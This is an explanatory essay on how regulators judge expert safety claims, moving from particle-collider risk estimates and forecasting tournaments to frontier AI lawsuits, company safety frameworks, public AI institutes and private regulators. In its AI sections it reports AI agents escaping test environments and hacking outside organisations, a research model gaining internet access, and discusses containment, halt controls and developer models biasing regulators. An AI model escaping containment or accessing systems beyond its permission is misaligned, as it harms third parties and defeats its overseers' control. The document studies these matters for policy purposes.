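Probably more than 1 in 1,000 scientific papers have serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They sort errors into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong, as when one of two teams working on a Mars spacecraft used metric units and the other did not. A model can leave something out, as in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, where the designers overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7 and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The underlying theory can also change. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment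 Risk*, advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders could not make black holes.

Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. The CERN team's 1999 paper needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, far larger than the risk the paper calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument about new physics could be reliable enough to justify treating that figure as the whole risk.

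The difficult part of the formula is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. The illustration used 1 in 100,000, but nobody knows how to measure this risk for a real collider. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and that only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments as good as CERN's is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that the risk given a flaw must then be below 0.15 percent, and they consider it too bold to assume this without further argument. That seems a little harsh on the physicists, because even if Giddings and Mangano were wrong about white dwarfs, a disaster would still require extra dimensions, a failure of Hawking radiation and some unknown way for black holes to lose their charge. But a deeper mistake about gravity might undermine several of these reassurances at once.

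The formula does not make every activity look dangerous. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no more reason to fear dropping it than holding it. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. They say that even if their method had a 90 percent chance of being wrong, it should still raise some very small estimates about a hundredfold.

### Specialists and skilled forecasters

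Physicists estimating the risks of their own collider have an interest in a low figure, but specialists don't always give lower figures than outsiders. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, or "superforecasters," generalists who had done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead.

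*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online with others of their own type and revised their answers. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the participants debated and revised again. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

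The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Group | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and four months of debate barely changed this. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that such stubbornness makes more sense if people were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their estimates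 reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each subject.

The specialists may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, according to comments under the announcement that quote the full report. Effective altruism is a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously. One commenter also says that about half of the specialists dropped out. Scientists who join a tournament about extinction risks are probably more worried than most of their colleagues. Specialists who study a danger for a living may therefore overestimate it, though those who want to run a risky experiment may underestimate its danger.

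By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 short-term questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that specialists answering questions in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

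Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. Specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The specialists were closer on this question, but accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so the scores can't show which group to believe about extinction.

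An estimate of a probability may depend more on how the question is asked than on who answers it. When the researchers surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates roughly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, but had not tested this. A regulator who asks scientists for a very small probability should perhaps ask for it in both forms and check whether the answers agree.

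### What an outsider can check, and what would settle the question

A lawyer who can't follow the physics can still find out whether a published figure is an estimate or an upper limit, and whether it covers a year or the whole life of a machine. Anyone who asked these questions in 1999 could have seen that an upper limit of 1 in 500 million on the yearly risk did not make Brookhaven safe for 500 million years. Johnson, who is not a physicist, found Kent's error.

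An outsider can also ask what would still protect the public if the main argument failed. In 1999, the Moon argument and the supernova argument each had a gap that the physicists themselves had described. By 2008, CERN's assessors could name a further safeguard at each point where a critic might object. An outsider can also ask who has independently repeated the calculation, and whether officials reconsidered their approval after the calculation was revised. Kent argues that governments should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment, so that scientists can't choose a standard that their own project happens to meet.

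These checks can reveal a weak safety case, but they can't show whether scientists generally underestimate the risks of their own work. There have been very few collider assessments, and the specialists in the tournament did not forecast the risks of their own experiments. A direct test could use laboratory accidents, which are common enough to count. Before each year, laboratory heads would forecast how many spills, equipment failures and infections their laboratories would have. Safety officers from other institutions and skilled generalists would make the same forecasts from the same records. If the laboratory heads were consistently too optimistic and the other forecasters were not, the likely reason would be the heads' closeness to the work. Independent inspectors would have to count the accidents, since a laboratory could otherwise make its forecast come true by not reporting them.

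Even a clear result would apply mainly to ordinary accidents. Someone who predicts spills well may still misjudge what a new virus would do outside the laboratory. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that forecasting tournaments suit extinction risks poorly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and the results will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about long-term dangers, but not whether those views are right.

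## How far the lessons carry over to advanced AI

The physicists who assessed the colliders thought a disaster was practically impossible, but some of the people who build advanced AI are much less reassuring about their own work. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), an Associated Press report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few competitors develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Regulators face the same difficulty with these systems as with a collider or a modified virus, because most of the people who understand frontier AI best work for its developers.

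### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A developer knows how it trained a model, which safety tests the model failed and what the model did inside the company. Outsiders mostly learn these things when the company tells them or something goes wrong. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions) escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's online platform. OpenAI allegedly took days to notice. If so, even full disclosure would not have alerted regulators during those days, because OpenAI did not know about the escape either.

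The developers' commercial interests make AI different from most of the earlier cases. CERN is a public laboratory, and NIH paid for the H5N1 experiments. The main AI developers are private companies competing for customers and investors, so a government can't stop their work by withdrawing a research grant, the tool on which most American pathogen policy depends. Developers' interests probably also differ from the public's more than virologists' do, which weakens the argument for delegating decisions to the experts.

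On the other hand, people who admit a danger against their own interest are more believable than people who deny one. Skeptics reply that talk of danger advertises how powerful a product is, and may encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. That is a reasonable suspicion about a speech. It is less convincing about the share-offering documents Anthropic filed in November 2026, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. (Lawyers do tend to list every conceivable risk in such documents, since investors can sue over one that the company left out.)

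If Anthropic is right about insurers, a law requiring full cover for AI catastrophes would amount to a ban.

No agreed method exists for calculating the risk from AI. The collider physicists shared a theory and had evidence from billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, but there is no comparable natural record for advanced AI. Developers can test a model, but the results show only how it behaved in those tests. In the forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Amodei's figure is a personal judgement, and "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes short of extinction.

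In Posner's arithmetic, the expected loss depends heavily on the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the figure did refer to extinction. At Posner's very low price of $600 trillion, a 1 in 4 chance would mean an expected loss of $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A chance a thousand times lower would reduce the expected loss to $150 billion, which the benefits of AI might well exceed. But valuing each life at $5 million instead of Posner's $50,000 would raise even that smaller loss to $15 trillion.

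Frontier AI also changes faster than the systems built to regulate science. Britain licenses an embryo research project for up to three years, and an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. Courts are slow too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a federal judge didn't send the case back to state court until September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Rules about how a company tests and contains its models would go out of date more slowly than rules about a particular model.

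AI regulators do have one advantage, because AI has already caused many small incidents, whereas the colliders had no near misses to study. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) mentions an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The nonprofits behind the complaint list a false report to the Philadelphia police, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. A regulator could check developers' forecasts against these incidents, as it could with laboratory accidents.

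### Asking a court to stop development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people challenge business practices that are unlawful or unfair.

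Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
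- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that harm the health or comfort of a community. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organization could meet the requirement this way, so the suit may get further than the Hawaii case against the Large Hadron Collider. The judge also won't have to deal with a foreign laboratory protected by treaty, since Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco.

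The nonprofits base much of their argument on the companies' own words. They quote Amodei's estimate, Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction" and a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. This is a clever way to argue before a judge who lacks technical training. Under Johnson's method, the court considers how far to trust a developer's assurance of safety, but these developers have partly conceded the danger.

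Altman's concession is weaker than the nonprofits need. He was talking about AI in general, before OpenAI had built anything, but a judge has to decide about particular companies and what they do next. The companies could also argue that stopping five American developers would leave less careful ones free to continue, in China for example, and a judge couldn't tell from executives' quotations whether that is true. If the nonprofits won, companies might also stop discussing danger in public, which would leave regulators knowing even less.

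California nonprofits want a court to bar both more capable AI systems and AI that conducts or directs research into them on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Any such order would need a definition of "more capable" that a court could apply. A model may be better than its predecessor at programming and worse at chemistry, so the judge would need a way to decide whether it was more capable overall.

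| Plaintiff | Limit on development | What the judge would have to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | No more capable systems | How to compare the abilities of two models |
| Florida | No new models without independent safeguards | Whether the safeguards are independent and adequate |
| Eight other states | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Whether a model really has those values |

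Florida's request would require the least of a judge, who could appoint or approve an outside overseer to do the technical work. This oversight resembles the independent safety review a court might have required of CERN. Florida's lawyers wrote of OpenAI's leaders that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The eight states' condition would be much harder to apply, because researchers have no reliable way to confirm what values a model has.

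Claims Journal reported that Florida's motion was still pending as of November 13. No defendant had responded to the nonprofits' suit by then, and no court appears to have ruled on either request by early December.

### Company frameworks

The Trump administration has mostly encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so developers write many of the rules for their own research. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework. Generally, the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the company promises to strengthen safeguards before developing the model further or releasing it.

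This closely resembles Asilomar's principle of matching containment to the estimated risk. But the scientists at Asilomar came from many competing laboratories and agreed on a common scale, whereas each AI company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. A California law, SB 53, has since January 2026 required large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them and report serious safety incidents to the state. Companies can be penalized for violating their frameworks, but they still largely decide what those frameworks require.

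OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a failure and the company's safeguards. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

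These are serious measures, and an outside regulator would have struggled to design them. Some would be easy for a non-expert to check. For example, an inspector who knows nothing about neural networks can order a halt and time how long it takes. Judging a safety case is much harder. If the reviewers work for the company that wrote it, the safety case will have the same weakness as CERN's safety report, however able the reviewers are.

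The pause was much more limited than the one in 1974. Biologists waited about seven months for a conference at which many laboratories agreed on rules, while OpenAI resumed after eleven days, when it decided it was ready. Florida's pressure did not cause the pause, which began eight days before the state filed its motion. But after the filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said training would not resume until the company had additional safeguards, and the lawsuit may have given the company a reason to be specific about them.

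A pause by one company also does little to slow the others. A biologist who stopped for seven months risked losing credit for a discovery, but an AI company that stops alone can lose customers and investors. Competitors could avoid this by pausing together, but agreements between rivals to hold back products are generally suspect under competition law. Bot Mutiny mentions a CBS News report of another lawsuit, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow development. The companies are therefore being sued both for going ahead and for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Congress could remove the legal risk of pausing together by allowing safety agreements under public supervision.

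### Public institutes

Several governments employ their own AI specialists. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced a similar body the same month. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency. Unlike these two bodies, the European Commission's AI Office enforces a law, the EU AI Act, as well as studying models.

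The staff and budget figures in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so they may understate what these bodies have now.

| Body | Staff and money | Powers over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year | Founded without any | By agreement with companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Founded without any | By agreement with companies |
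| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists | Can demand information, restrict models and impose fines | Can require access to evaluate a model |

The British institute has a large technical staff but depends on companies' goodwill for access. A company can choose which models to share and how long the testers get with them. It may also share less after a critical report, which gives the institute a reason to soften its criticism. Inspectors of American pathogen laboratories, by contrast, can arrive unannounced.

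The EU AI Office has the stronger legal position. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarizes, the office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organizations, but legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. One reason it might not is that the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, even though a dangerous model could escape during that period. Goldberg complains that American law takes effect only once a technology reaches the market, and the same may be true of part of European AI law.

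Legal power doesn't make up for missing expertise either. The SEC could have demanded the records that would have exposed Madoff, but its staff didn't see why they needed them. An official who receives a thousand pages from an AI company has to notice which test is missing. That takes people who have recently done such tests, and most of them come from the companies or could get jobs there. The British institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies offer.

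An institute that pays its own testers is less dependent on AI companies than a regulator that knows only what the companies report, even if the institute's staff have ties to the industry. It would be even more useful if it had a legal right to examine the most capable models while the companies are using them only internally.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments may never be able to pay enough to keep up. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that private companies do most of the regulating. Their scheme has three levels:

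1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It also licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve them.
2. The private regulators compete to find the best ways of reaching those outcomes. They write detailed requirements, inspect developers and enforce compliance.
3. Every AI developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.

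Elected governments set the goals, and private regulators choose the methods. These regulators can pay market salaries and change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. A government would also need fewer experts to oversee a handful of private regulators than to examine every model itself.

The obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose that a careful private regulator costs a developer $50 million a year in fees and delays, while a lax one costs $10 million. Suppose also that if the government discovers the laxness, it withdraws that regulator's license and the developer loses $200 million while it moves to another. A developer that thinks only about money will choose the careful regulator if the annual chance of discovery is above

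$40 million / $200 million = 20 percent

Someone in government therefore has to be able to tell a careful test from a lax one. Officials can do this from the results when harm is common. If the scheme covered self-driving cars, for example, they could count deaths per million miles. With catastrophes, they would have nothing to count until it was too late, so they would have to judge the quality of the methods instead. They need experts who don't work for the private regulators to do this.

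Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold mortgage investments paid the agencies to rate those investments, and many received top ratings. Regulators had formally recognized the agencies but seldom challenged how they reached their ratings.

Protection from lawsuits would make a lax private regulator even more attractive. An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection when victims sued. Shavell's argument against treating compliance as a full defense applies here too.

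### Who influences whom

The scheme's critics might also point out that one of its two proposers co-founded a company the scheme would regulate. This is an example of industry helping to decide which solutions governments consider, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about this kind of influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten named industry's influence over academic research. Nine mentioned information management, in which companies control what policymakers learn. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities.

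The study doesn't measure how much influence companies have. Its seventeen participants were chosen for their knowledge of AI policy, so they aren't a representative sample, and the counts show how many of them mentioned each channel of influence, not how well it works. Still, the counts suggest that giving regulators better information would address only part of the problem. A regulator with excellent data on chatbots may still neglect what happens inside the companies if nobody has put it on the agenda.

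Companies' political spending has become more visible since those interviews. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund of more than $100 million for candidates who favor light regulation of AI. This is strong evidence that parts of the industry are trying to influence policy, but it shows little about whether policymakers depend on the industry's expertise, since a company can also give money to a politician who understands AI well.

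A different worry, argued at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, is that AI policy defers too much to technologists. There is a good case for this view. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of how employers will respond to them, how an army would use them or how hard it is to grow a pathogen. Economists, soldiers and biologists know more about those questions, though they may know little about AI. Technologists may also overestimate how quickly a working system will change the world, because they work with it every day but seldom see the hospitals or ministries that would have to adopt it.

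The Mercatus argument and the interview study both imply that it is risky for a regulator to hear mainly from AI companies, but they differ about the likely mistake. The experts in the interviews feared weak rules, while a critic of technologists' alarm might fear strict rules based on speculation. A regulator that gives non-technologists more say will still need technical expertise, because an economist's forecast about AI depends on what the next model can do. It also matters whom the regulator asks about each step in an argument. If a company warns that its model could help terrorists, its engineers can describe the model's answers, but a biosafety specialist should judge whether those answers would work in a laboratory.

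### When a government can check the finding

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, gives some idea of what AI oversight could look like if governments had deep expertise of their own. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

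The British agency could judge for itself how alarmed to be, without relying on the companies. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. He kept the existing timetable, under which the most important systems should move to newer cryptography by the end of 2030. The NSA, by contrast, urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move at once.

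That week the British agency also assessed separate Anthropic research on a theoretical quantum-computer attack against the newer cryptography. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the agency advised carrying on with the planned move. So within a few days the agency had distinguished a real problem with current systems from a result that called for no change of plan.

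Governments can do this partly because they have employed cryptographers for generations, for spying as well as defense. These specialists have careers outside the AI industry and don't need its permission to work. Claims about cryptography are also easier to check than claims about AI. An expert can test a claimed way to break a code by checking the mathematics or trying the attack, but there is no such test for a claim that a model will never deceive its users.

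The British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin does not report who checked it, so Whitehouse may have been relying partly on the NSA's judgement. That would still be different from relying on the companies, since the NSA has its own specialists and doesn't sell AI models.

The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can gain from a weakness that everyone else would want fixed. In 2014 American officials dropped a random-number generator from a federal standard after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. An AI institute inside a security agency could face a similar conflict if its government wanted to use a dangerous ability the institute had found.

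### Using AI to regulate AI

An AI model that can find a flaw in a code might also help an official find one in a safety case. It could check the arithmetic and compare what a company told investors with what it told the regulator. It could also list unanswered objections, work that Johnson would have a judge do by hand. A regulator might use a model to read thousands of incident reports that no human staff would have time for.

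AI models could help regulators in small fields, where every competent person knows the applicant. A model can answer questions about virology, and it doesn't depend on virologists for grants or references. But in frontier AI, the companies under review make the most capable models, so a regulator that relied on one would be using a firm's product to help judge that firm.

If a regulator relied on a developer's model for technical advice, the answers could be biased even if the developer didn't cheat. The developer chooses the training material and rewards answers it considers good, so the model's answers may present the developer's usual safety arguments as sensible. The regulator would find this hard to notice because the answers would be fluent and mostly right. The developer could also learn from the regulator's questions which weaknesses were under investigation, unless the regulator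 ran the model on its own computers. It could also change or withdraw the model during an inquiry.

As with human experts, a second company's model would help only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. OpenAI's use of its strongest models to test its own containment would have the same problem if those models miss the same flaws as the people who designed it.

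A rival's model might also be biased against the company under review, or in favor of the whole industry. Models with published weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, avoid some of these difficulties because an agency can run them privately and keep the same version for years. However, they may be less capable than the systems the agency has to assess.

An official who can't check a model's reasoning is in much the same position as Goldman's novice facing an expert, but can establish the model's track record far more quickly. The regulator could test the model on several hundred safety cases, some with planted flaws. It would have to keep the cases secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It should also include safety cases from the model's own developer, with the company's name removed from some copies. If the model found fewer flaws in the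 copies that showed the name, the regulator would have direct evidence of bias.

The safest tasks to give a model are those where someone else can easily confirm the answer. If a model is used to find safeguards that depend on the same power supply, an inspector can go and check each one it identifies. But there is nothing specific an inspector can look at to confirm a model's conclusion that a safety case contains no serious flaw, so the regulator is again depending on expert work it cannot check.
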